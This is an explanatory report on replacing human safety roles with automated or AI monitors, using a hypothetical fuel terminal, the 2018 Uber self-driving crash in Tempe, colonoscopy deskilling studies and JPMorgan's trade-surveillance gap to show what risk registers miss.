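# Replacing Human Safety Roles with Automated or AI Monitors: The New Risks and Whether Risk Registers Record Them

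## Safety roles, automated monitors and risk registers

A safety role is a job, or part of a job, whose purpose is to notice danger, respond to it or oversee those who do. A lifeguard has one, and so does a hotel night porter who watches the fire panel. Organisations increasingly give this work to automated monitors, which track a process and raise an alert, or act, without a person checking first. Many are old and simple, such as a gas detector that compares a reading with a threshold an engineer chose. An AI monitor uses a model that developers train on many examples, such as images of smoke, because nobody can write a rule that covers them all.

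Many organisations also keep a risk register, a list of what could go wrong, with a score, an owner and the existing safeguards for each entry. A person in a safety role is often one of those safeguards. So when a machine takes over the role, someone has to check that the machine works and also find the register entries that relied on the person.

### The work, and the ways of reorganising it

Safety work comes in three kinds, and one person often does all of them. Monitoring means watching for signs of danger. Response means acting on those signs, for example by shutting a valve, calling the fire brigade or getting people out. Oversight means supervising the people or machines that monitor and respond, and stepping in when they do it badly.

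At a hypothetical fuel terminal, where road tankers load from storage tanks, one watch officer is on duty at night. The officer watches 40 cameras and the gas alarms, telephones the response team when something is wrong, and checks on lone workers, such as a technician repairing a pump at the far end of the site. Watching the screens is monitoring, and telephoning the team is response. Checking on the technician is partly monitoring, because the officer finds out whether she is all right, and partly oversight, because the officer finds out whether she is still working as her permit requires.

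The terminal's managers now propose to replace the officer with an AI monitor. The software would receive the camera feeds and gas alarms and send alerts to an on-call, off-site supervisor, who would decide whether to phone the response team. The proposal does not mention lone workers.

An employer can reorganise a safety role by removing it outright, by merging it with another job, so that whoever watches the alarms also runs the front desk, or by moving the work off site, as when one remote control room replaces guards at a dozen buildings. It can also keep the person but turn the job into supervising a machine, which introduces automation complacency, the tendency of people to watch poorly when the system they supervise seldom fails. Actual changes often combine these, and the terminal's plan combines all four. It removes the post on site and moves the decision to call for help elsewhere,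 to a supervisor who has other duties and whose part in the night watch is now to respond to a machine.

### Why organisations do it

The managers have a good case, and part of it is money. A twelve-hour post, filled every night of the year, takes 4,380 hours of work. If an employee works about 1,750 hours a year, the terminal pays two and a half salaries to fill that post. Managers sometimes count on such savings too early. *The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (2025), a UK Cabinet Office guide by Government Communications, describes a hypothetical team head under budget pressure who cuts posts because he assumes that AI assistants will let fewer people do the essential work. Government Communications accepts that he may be right about some simple tasks, but doubts it for work that depends on institutional knowledge, specific expertise or relationships.

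Attention is a better argument for automated monitoring than cost. An officer who gives each of 40 cameras five seconds needs 200 seconds to check them all, and so looks directly at each one for only a fortieth of the night. This slightly understates what a good officer sees, since good officers don't check the cameras in strict order and can notice movement at the edge of their vision. Software can process all 40 feeds without a break all night, whereas people's attention tends to decline over a long, uneventful watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Software can also send an alert to a phone within seconds, while an officer may be looking at another screen or speaking to a driver.

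Keeping the officer is therefore a risky choice too. In *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises organisations to identify the risks of failing to pursue an opportunity as well. A terminal that turns down a better monitor and relies on a tired officer should list that risk with the others. A fair comparison would cover everything the officer does and everything the new arrangement does. A trial of the software on recorded camera footage would settle only part of that.

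### Controls, and the scores before and after them

A control is anything an organisation relies on to make a harmful event less likely or less severe. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) also counts actions that make the organisation more likely to reach its goals. A control can be a valve, a procedure or a person. The terminal's officer is a control against leaks, against intruders, and against an injured technician lying undiscovered until morning.

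Inherent risk is the level of risk before counting the controls, and residual risk is the level after. The difference between them is the organisation's estimate of how much its controls reduce the risk if they work. For example, the *AI Risk Register Template* from Aona AI, a software vendor, instructs users to score residual risk "assuming the controls operate as intended".

The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (September 2026) has teams score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. For likelihood, 1 means a probability under 5%, 2 means 5% to 20%, 3 means 20% to 50%, 4 means 50% to 80%, and 5 means over 80%. For impact, 1 means negligible and 5 means catastrophic. NIST calls the product of likelihood and impact the risk exposure.

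Scores like these are easy to compare, but they can hide large differences in risk. A rare catastrophe (1 × 5) and a near-certain nuisance (5 × 1) both score 5. An event whose probability rises from one in a thousand to one in twenty-five becomes forty times more likely, but its likelihood score stays at 1. The published impact scale also suits offices better than fuel terminals. Its catastrophic level for business impact starts at a loss of more than £1 million or more than 24 hours of downtime. Its staff column covers things such as turnover, absenteeism, training costs and morale but has no line for injury or death, so a terminal would have to write its own.

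### One row of a register

Before the change, the invented terminal's risk register might contain the following row, shown here with each column as a line. The terminal uses the UK Government's likelihood bands, applied to the chance in any one year, and its own impact scale.

| Column | Entry | What the column means |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | T-07 | A label that lets other documents point to the row |
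| Risk | Fuel vapour escapes at night, nobody notices, and it ignites | The event that the organisation fears, with its cause and consequence |
| Category | People and environment | The family of risks to which the row belongs |
| Inherent score | Likelihood 3 × impact 5 = 15 | The level of risk with no controls counted |
| Controls | Gas alarms; night watch officer; response team | What the organisation relies on to lower the risk |
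| Control owner | Operations manager | The person who answers for the controls working |
| Residual score | Likelihood 1 × impact 4 = 4 | The level of risk if the controls work as intended |
| Treatment | Limit the risk through the controls; accept the rest | The choice among avoiding, limiting, transferring and accepting the risk |
| Risk owner | Terminal manager | The person who answers for the risk as a whole |
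| Status | Accepted | Whether work on the risk is still going on |
| Next review | 1 March | The date by which someone must look at the row again |

The treatment column follows the four options in the UK Government toolkit. The choice between them depends on the organisation's risk appetite, which is the amount and type of risk its leaders are willing to take. A residual score of 4 out of 25 would satisfy most boards.

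The score of 4 reflects two reductions. Likelihood drops from 3 to 1 because someone is there to act on a leak before the vapour ignites, and impact drops from 5 to 4 because help arrives early. The row lists three controls, but at night the officer is the one who hears the gas alarms and summons the response team, so the other two controls depend on the officer. When the officer leaves, the entry in the controls column becomes false, but the score stays at 4 until somebody scores the row again. The row doesn't cover the check on lone workers, which would need its own row, and the terminal may or may not have one.

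### Who looks after the list

Enterprise risk management is the organisation-wide process of identifying, scoring, treating and reporting risks. NIST divides it into six steps: establish the context, identify the risks, analyse how likely and how harmful each one is, rank them by exposure, choose and carry out a response, then monitor the results and adjust. Each site or department keeps its own risk register. Staff at higher levels combine the registers and reduce them to a risk profile, which the US government defines as a ranked inventory of the most significant risks, so it omits the others.

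Some such narrowing is unavoidable, because no board can read every row. When Government Communications prepared to roll out Assist, its own AI writing tool for civil servants, the team thought of more than 100 hypothetical risks and cut them to 33 priorities, which it kept revising as evidence came in. A row with a residual score of 4 would be an obvious one to cut. A more basic limit is that a register covers only the risks someone has identified. The standard definition, which NIST takes from the International Organization for Standardization, is a "record of information about identified risks". If nobody thinks of a risk at the second step, there is nothing to score or rank at the third and fourth.

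The three lines model is the usual account of who does this work. The first line is the managers and staff who deliver the organisation's product or service and own the risks that come with it. The second line is the specialists in risk, compliance, security or quality who advise the first line, monitor how it manages risk and challenge it. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management, answers to the board, and objectively assesses whether the arrangements for managing risk are adequate and work. The IIA warns against reading the numbers as a sequence, since all three lines operate at the same time.

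The current version of the Three Lines Model came out on 8 July 2026 and replaced an earlier position paper, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position*. Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the revision keeps the core structure and covers accountability, independence and coordination more fully.

At the terminal, the watch officer belongs to the first line, even though the whole job is watching, because second-line monitoring means checking how managers handle risk. The terminal manager is also in the first line, and may propose the change, own row T-07 and benefit from the saving. The company's safety department can object if it is told of the plan. It has some distance from the terminal manager, but under the IIA's earlier paper, second-line roles remain part of management's responsibilities and are never fully independent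 of it. Internal audit is independent of management, and protects that independence by taking no management decisions and by declining to give assurance on activities that it runs or has recently run. Auditors therefore cannot make the decision about the officer, but they can advise beforehand or examine the result.

In many organisations the lines do not share what they know. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 2,000 people in risk, audit and compliance, conducted by Wolters Kluwer, a publisher that also sells audit software. In 60% of their organisations, work on a joint approach had not begun or was at an early stage, and only 9% had a mature one. The same article recommends automating some of this oversight too, with AI systems that track which risks have controls and send an alert when they find a risk that nobody monitors.

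### Does anyone write down what the change puts at risk?

The UK Government's *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, which sets risk management principles for government departments and other public bodies, calls for risk to be considered when appraising options and making significant decisions, including those about major new projects. Some organisations also have a procedure called management of change, which requires someone to assess and approve a proposed change before it happens. But an organisation may not regard replacing one night officer as a major project, and assessors find only the risks they think to look for.

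AI-specific guidance is uneven on this point. The UK Government toolkit has a long list of questions in nine categories, including finance, fairness, security and safety, but none is about the duties of the person whom the system replaces. A careful team might still identify those duties through the broader question of whether new safety issues could arise once the system is in use, and the toolkit's separate list of possible impacts includes the loss of human skills and the difficulty of going back to manual work. The Government Communications guide comes closer, because one of its six risk categories covers the removal of people from roles and prompts teams to consider whether there are tasks that only a human can fulfil. However, the guide is mainly for tools that staff use directly rather than more automated systems in the background, and software that watches 40 cameras through the night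 looks much more like the latter.

The terminal's project team could work through the longer list and record that the model is accurate, secure and lawful, but never write down that somebody used to call the technician at the far pump. All of those entries would be about the machine, and the team might not add one about what the change itself puts at risk.

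## What is lost when a human safety role is removed or merged

In the autumn of 2017, Uber merged two jobs in its self-driving test cars, a change much like the terminal's. About five months later, one of the cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), covers the staffing decision as well as the seconds before impact.

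### The crash in Tempe

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group tested the self-driving software it was developing on public roads in modified Volvo SUVs. The software did all the driving along a mapped route. An employee, called a vehicle operator, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if anything went wrong. Uber trained operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake.

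Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of these cars was travelling at the 45 mph speed limit when a 49-year-old woman pushed a bicycle across the road ahead of it, where there was no crosswalk. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from crosswalks, and it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other". With each change it treated her as a new object with no past movements, so it could not predict her path.

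The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding the woman would have required harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. Uber had also programmed it to wait one second in an emergency, partly in case of a false alarm and partly to let the operator take control. After that second, the software sounded an alert and began to brake gently. The operator started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

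The NTSB calculated that a driver could have stopped short of the woman only by braking hard about two seconds before impact or earlier. The software identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and alerted the operator at 0.2 seconds, so even an immediate alert would have come too late. To stop in time, the operator had to notice the danger before the software did. An attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to see the woman and respond.

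Uber had already removed another safeguard by switching off the Volvo's factory collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's software was driving. It did so because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The factory system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

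With that system off, safety depended on the operator, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the previous lap, along the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. At the speed limit, a car covers more than 500 metres in that time. In the last three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times. The final look began about six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds.

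The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of such tests, as contributing factors.

### What the co-pilot had been doing

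When the operator joined Uber in June 2017, each test car carried two people. The driver watched the road, while a co-pilot in the passenger seat used a laptop to follow the car's path and "tag" unusual events, or note them for the engineers. Uber then fitted the cars with a tablet that let a driver tag an event with one or two touches, and it merged the two jobs in September and October 2017. Uber told the NTSB that the tablet made tagging simple enough for one person to do both jobs, and that the merger allowed it to run more test cars.

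This argument is reasonable for tagging, but Uber also trained co-pilots to spot abnormal driving by the car, call out road signs, help to navigate and talk to the operations centre, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. The NTSB's main report adds two functions that a job description would probably not include. The co-pilot provided redundancy, as a second person who might notice a hazard and act on it, and was also a reminder to the driver of the driver's own job.

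| Duty | With two operators | With one operator | Where Uber had listed the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the road and take over in an emergency | Driver | Driver | In the job, and in its reason for the merger |
| Tag unusual events | Co-pilot, on a laptop | Driver, on a tablet | In the job, and in its reason for the merger |
| Spot abnormal driving, call out signs, help navigate | Co-pilot | Driver, without help | In the co-pilot's job only |
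| Talk to the operations centre | Co-pilot | Driver | In the co-pilot's job only |
| Notice a hazard that the driver has missed | Co-pilot | Nobody | Not listed as a duty |
| Remind the driver, by being there, to stay attentive | Co-pilot | Nobody | Not listed as a duty |
| See and report rule-breaking in the car | Co-pilot | Nobody in the car; a camera recorded the driver | In a general policy for all operators |

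The last row of the table is an inference, though a fairly safe one. Uber encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke its rules, and a driver who streams a television show beside a colleague can expect a complaint, or at least a remark. After the merger, the inward-facing camera was the only way to catch her. Supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed the recordings, and that when they did, it was usually because someone had already reported a possible violation. When Uber removed the second operator, it therefore also lost one of the main reasons to review the video.

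Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber used the recordings to identify 18 operators who had broken its phone rules, and it dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked the Tempe operator's recordings before the crash. She had no disciplinary record, and Uber had given her a bonus for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

The merged job was also harder than the driver's old one. Tagging had become simpler, but the driver now had to do it as well as watch the road, and she had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The NTSB concluded that the merger increased the demands on the driver and reduced redundancy.

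Uber was poorly equipped to notice this. Its testing division had a technical team for system safety but no dedicated safety manager to assess the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also had those duties. This was itself a merged safety role, since the person running the test operation was also the one who should have questioned how it ran.

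When Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. The new job description for the person in the passenger seat included monitoring the road and the software as a backup, a duty Uber had not listed when it removed it earlier. Uber also installed a camera that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor.

None of this proves that a co-pilot would have saved the woman's life. A co-pilot would have had the same few seconds to react and might have spent them looking at the laptop. Uber's record after the crash doesn't show whether a co-pilot makes the difference either, because Uber changed so much else at once. The company lowered its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph, kept to a one-mile loop, programmed the software to account for jaywalkers and left the Volvo's own automatic braking switched on.

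### Duties that nobody lists

Job descriptions mostly cover work that leaves a record, such as a tag in a database or a call in a log. They often omit work like a co-pilot keeping a driver off her phone, because when it succeeds there is no incident to record. They also omit duties that nobody assigned and that people do only because they happen to be there.

The watch officer at the fuel terminal probably has several duties like this. The officer might smell vapour on the way to the kitchen that has not reached a detector, see that a tanker driver looks ill, or notice at five in the morning that the technician's van is still by the far pump. The managers could find that the software did better than the officer on every task in the written procedure, and still lose these checks when it replaced the officer.

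In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) criticised the assumption that a machine can take a person's place in a system while everything else stays the same, apart from improvements such as fewer errors or lower costs. They saw this assumption in the lists, common since the 1950s, of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at" (hence "MABA-MABA"), which designers used to give each task to whichever did it better. Dekker and Woods argued that automation changes the work people do. It gives them new tasks, such as setting up the machine and interpreting its output, and new ways to make mistakes, and people change their habits around it. They therefore thought designers should ask how people and machines will work together, as well as which should do each task.

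At the terminal, software would watch the 40 screens, but somebody would then have to judge which alerts deserve a phone call and know whether a night without alerts means that the site is safe or that a camera has failed. The officer never had to do either, so a comparison that starts from the officer's old task list will leave out both tasks.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, had already described what happens to the operator in such a system. Designers often automate because they think people are unreliable. They automate what they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, an odd collection that nobody designed as a job. Two of these tasks, watching the automatic system for faults and taking over when it has one, are especially difficult for people.

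Uber's software fits this description closely. It could not anticipate jaywalkers, so Uber trained its operators to look out for them, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Uber therefore left the job of handling them to a person who only watched for most of a shift.

Bainbridge's paper and Dekker and Woods's are arguments based on experience with such systems, and neither reports an experiment. They explain why harm might follow when a machine takes over part of a job. The frequency and severity of that harm depend on how the remaining people behave.

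### Watching a system that seldom fails

The people who remain often watch badly, even when watching is their only job. The NTSB, reviewing research on automation complacency, cited evidence of it in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. Complacency is lower in simple tasks. It grows as failures become rarer, so making a monitor more reliable can make its supervisor worse at catching the remaining failures.

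Somebody who checks a machine a thousand times and finds nothing wrong learns that checking is usually a waste of effort. The Tempe operator had completed the test route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. She still chose to stream a show against her employer's rules, and the NTSB described one of her long looks away as a clear case of deliberate distraction. But it also called prolonged visual distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, so an employer should expect it from some of its staff and plan for it.

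The best summary of the experimental evidence is *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), which combined 18 experiments. It ranked automated systems by how much of the work they did, from gathering or analysing information for a person, to choosing an action, to carrying it out. More automation clearly improved performance while the system worked, and somewhat reduced workload. When the system failed, people with more automation performed worse and understood less of what was going on.

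The harm was most likely to appear when a system went from analysing information to choosing what to do. This suggests that the terminal's supervisor would still have to think about what is happening at pump 6 if the software only reported a possible leak there, but could simply agree if it also recommended whether to call the response team.

Onnasch and colleagues combined results by statistical significance, so their analysis is a better guide to the direction of these effects than to their size. Experiments are also short, so they can show how people respond to a failure after hours of smooth running, but not after the years a night supervisor might go without one.

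### Taking over late, and taking the blame

A person who hasn't been following events needs time to catch up before taking over. About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, the software alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. Even that quick response, to a clear request on an ordinary stretch of road, took 15 times as long as the 0.2 seconds she had between the later alert and the impact.

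Catching up takes longer in a control room. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand would come in a quarter or half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing before they took over. The terminal's supervisor would have no such chance. The officer would already have known that the night was foggy, but an alert might wake the supervisor at three in the morning with a picture of something that could be vapour or fog, and nobody on site to ask.

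Supervisors can also lack the authority to act. If the terminal's supervisor can telephone the response team but cannot order the drivers to stop loading, they are responsible for preventing a fire but lack the most direct means of preventing it. Uber seems to have recognised a similar problem after the crash, when it introduced a procedure that let any employee of the testing division raise a safety concern and request a halt to testing.

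An organisation can make this mistake without meaning to, because naming a responsible person is easy and looks like a control. Uber put a trained, licensed operator in every car with a clear instruction to intervene, but when one operator needed to, Uber's design gave her a fifth of a second's warning.

### Does skill fade?

Complacency affects how well people watch while the machine is running. Loss of skill, often called deskilling, is a separate problem that would remain even if they paid full attention. Bainbridge expected it because manual skills decline without practice, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may be inexperienced when they have to take over. She also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand, and that the next generation would never have learned to.

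The best-known recent test comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen, and in a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials it raised the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology) examined how doctors performed without the software once they were used to it.

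They used records from four Polish centres that had introduced the software in late 2021. The software was then switched on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been in practice for an average of 27.6 years.

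Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The later patients included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detection were about 31% lower after exposure to AI.

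It is less certain that AI caused the drop, because the study was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Busier doctors may have been less careful. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and other trends over time as possible explanations. Its search found direct evidence of deskilling in medicine only in this study.

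Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost skill. According to Scientific American, the researchers suggested that clinicians continuously exposed to such tools can become "less motivated, less focused". If so, the problem is closer to complacency that persists when the AI is off. The doctors also found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the growths that worry doctors more, with 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after.

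A more recent trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting effect. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the percentage of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, this was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group was significantly better or worse after AI than before it.

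This trial has weaknesses too. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could easily have missed a modest change. Its measure also excludes small polyps. If the Polish doctors mainly overlooked small growths, which would fit the steady number of advanced adenomas, both results could be right.

Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation for the difference. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The decline might therefore be real but temporary. That would reassure a hospital that decides to give up its software. It would help much less at the fuel terminal, where a monitor could fail without warning while the supervisor was fully used to relying on it.

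The evidence that skills fade after a few months of AI assistance is therefore still weak. Both studies also covered only doctors who kept doing the examination themselves while AI marked the screen. Neither measured what happens to people who stop doing the task and go years without practice.

### When does human oversight work?

An organisation that keeps a person in a supervising role should be able to say what that person needs to be useful. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, treats human oversight as one layer of control in a larger risk management system, because oversight cannot deal with every risk. Under the framework, oversight is effective if it makes harm less frequent and less severe.

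That is a stricter test than whether a supervisor exists, and it also includes the harm that supervisors sometimes cause. In one of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars, the operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. At the terminal, a supervisor could order drivers to evacuate towards a leak.

According to the framework, effective oversight may require supervisors to see how the AI system is performing on the particular risks they are watching for, understand why it produced an output and know how uncertain that output is. An alert that reads "possible vapour, pump 6, camera partly obscured" gives the terminal's supervisor more useful information than a red light. *Keeping an Eye on AI* also recommends ways of measuring whether oversight works, and suggests that effective oversight may often have to be shared among several people,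 levels of management or organisations.

Uber had most of what the framework requires. It had operators, supervisors above them and a camera in every car. But it rarely used the camera to check whether the operators were watching, and after it merged the operator roles, each car had only one operator. Its later arrangement, with two people in the car and a supervisor who receives a report when the driver looks away, is much closer to the framework. The framework comes from discussion among researchers, so its conditions are a reasonable starting checklist for a manager, but nobody has yet shown that meeting them is enough.

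### The person who left was often a poor monitor too

One objection is that these human safeguards never worked well, so losing them matters little. The co-pilot might have been bored as well, and the terminal's officer looks directly at each camera for only a fortieth of the night. The NTSB concluded that people are very poor at watching automation for failures.

The objection is often right about the task of watching. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the officer working alone would miss 40 out of 100 leaks and the software would miss 5. If the terminal has to choose between them, it should choose the software.

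An officer who misses far more leaks than the software can still be valuable as a second monitor. If the software misses 5 leaks in 100, the officer misses 40, and they miss them for unrelated reasons, both will miss only 40% of the software's 5, or 2 in 100. Removing the officer then raises the number of missed leaks from 2 to 5 in 100.

But the officer will probably become complacent. After the software has worked well for a year, the officer might miss 80 leaks out of 100 instead of 40. Together they would then miss 4, compared with 5 for the software alone. If they also have trouble with the same leaks, such as those in thick fog, the difference could disappear. The terminal would be paying two and a half salaries for very little extra detection, and could probably buy more safety by spending the money elsewhere. Removing the officer would also mean one fewer person on site to be hurt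 if the vapour ignites.

So the objection can defeat the argument for keeping someone to watch screens, but it has much less force against the rest of the job. An officer who misses 40% of leaks on camera may still be perfectly good at telephoning the response team, stopping a tanker driver or checking on the technician. The proposed software does none of these things, so replacing the officer with it would leave nobody doing them.

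The terminal doesn't necessarily have to keep the officer. A supervisor with the authority to stop loading could handle the drivers by radio. The technician could wear a device that raises an alarm when she stops moving, which might well bring help sooner than an officer who checks every few hours. Both would be new controls with their own costs and failures, and the managers will only introduce them if they know the officer was handling the drivers and checking on the technician.

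## How automated monitors fail

Software would remove several of the watch officer's failings. It doesn't tire, arrive late for a shift or ignore a friend's rule-breaking. It applies the same threshold every night, while two officers may disagree about how much haze warrants a phone call. In some jobs there is too much for people to check. Nobody could read the billions of orders that a large bank handles in a few years.

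Automation only shifts other human failings to different people. The supervisor who receives the alerts can be asleep, busy or complacent, and the engineer who sets up the software can make a mistake. Unlike an officer's tiredness on a single night, a wrong setting affects every night until someone finds it.

The monitor can also fail in ways of its own. The table lists six failures, with an example of each from the fuel terminal.

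| Failure | Example at the terminal | What the supervisor's phone shows |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | The software classes a vapour cloud as fog | Nothing |
| False alarm | The software classes fog as a vapour cloud | An alert |
| Coverage gap | No camera points at the ground behind tank 3 | Nothing |
| Silent outage | A camera feed freezes on its last picture | Nothing |
| Drift | New floodlights change how vapour looks on camera, so the software misses more leaks | Fewer real alerts, which is hard to notice |
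| Alert that reaches nobody able to act | The supervisor's phone is off when the alert arrives | An alert, but too late |

A miss, a coverage gap and a silent outage all look the same as a safe night.

### Misses and false alarms

Most monitors score each event and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces fewer misses but more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. To reduce both, an organisation needs a better sensor or model.

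Balancing missed dangers against false alarms is hard when danger is rare. Suppose a monitor processes 1,000,000 events, 100 of them dangerous. It catches 90% of the dangerous events and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous events | Harmless events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| No alert | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

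Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts are real, or about one in 112. The monitor flags 90% of dangerous events and 1% of harmless ones, but harmless events outnumber dangerous ones by almost 10,000 to one, so false alerts far outnumber real ones. The mistake of ignoring this imbalance is called base-rate neglect.

Catching more of the dangerous events would barely change the share of alerts that are real. If the monitor caught all 100, the share would still be just under 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to about 8%. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless event in 11,000.

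The same table shows why a supplier's claim of "99% accuracy" means little. This monitor classifies 98.999% of events correctly, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would classify 99.99% correctly, because it would be wrong only about the 100 dangerous events.

The monitor is still useful. One in 10,000 of all events is dangerous, compared with about one in 99,000 of those it doesn't flag, so the absence of an alert from a working monitor is good evidence that an event is safe. The drawback is the extra work for whoever has to deal with the alerts.

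False alarms could be a heavy burden at the terminal. If the software checked one clip a minute from each of the 40 cameras, it would check 28,800 clips in a twelve-hour night. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it would send about 288 false alerts, one every two and a half minutes. The supplier could group repeated alerts from the same foggy camera, which would help a lot. But the officer could have settled many of the rest by looking out of the window, and the off-site supervisor can't. A supervisor who gets a false alert every few minutes will probably mute the phone or ask for a higher alert threshold, and either makes it more likely that a real incident will be missed.

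### A coverage gap at JPMorgan

A coverage gap is a place, time or type of event that the monitor does not observe. It doesn't affect the measured miss rate if engineers calculate that rate only from events that reached the software. If the terminal's software catches 90% of the leaks on camera, but a fifth of leaks happen off camera, it catches 72% of all leaks.

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, had a gap in its trade monitoring for about seven years before it noticed. Regulators expect banks to watch their own and their clients' trading for misconduct such as spoofing, which means misleading others by placing orders the trader intends to cancel. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, described what went wrong in *In the Matter of J.P. Morgan Securities LLC* (2024), and the bank admitted the facts about the gap's size and causes.

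In about 2014 the bank began to monitor futures trading with another company's software. The software needed a feed of orders and trades from each exchange, and the bank failed to configure some of the feeds properly. On one US exchange, which the CFTC did not name, more than 99% of order messages from 2014 to 2021, billions in all, never reached the surveillance systems. According to the bank, these messages came largely from three algorithmic trading firms to which it gave access to the exchange.

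Every quarter, the bank checked whether some of the data in its surveillance systems was complete. It excluded the feeds that came directly from exchanges because it assumed that an exchange was a "golden source" whose data needed no testing. But even if an exchange sent perfect data, the bank's software might not have received it.

The gap also remained after the bank settled CFTC charges over spoofing and poor supervision in September 2020. The bank told the CFTC that its systems now monitored trades on more than 40 futures and options exchanges, but that number did not measure how much of the trading on each exchange reached the software. The bank said that it did not know about the gap at the time. It found the problem in June 2021, while connecting a new exchange, and a worldwide review then found gaps of varying size on at least 30 trading venues.

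In March 2024 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined JPMorgan $250 million, and the Federal Reserve (2024) fined it about $98.2 million. The CFTC fined it another $200 million in May but credited $100 million of the earlier payments, bringing the total to about $448 million. *In the Matter of JPMorgan Chase Bank, N.A.* (OCC, 2024) criticised the bank's governance of the venues where it traded as well as the missing data. The bank neither admitted nor denied these findings. The OCC (2024) also ordered the bank to seek the agency's non-objection before adding any new venue. It ended that order in March 2026 without giving a reason (Bloomberg Law, *JPMorgan Released From OCC Order Over Trading Surveillance Gaps*, 2026).

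The CFTC penalized the bank for failing to monitor and did not need to prove that any misconduct had gone undetected. It ordered the bank to look for past misconduct. Human monitors could not have read billions of messages, so the case does not support returning to them. The bank needed to compare the messages each exchange had sent with the messages its own software had received.

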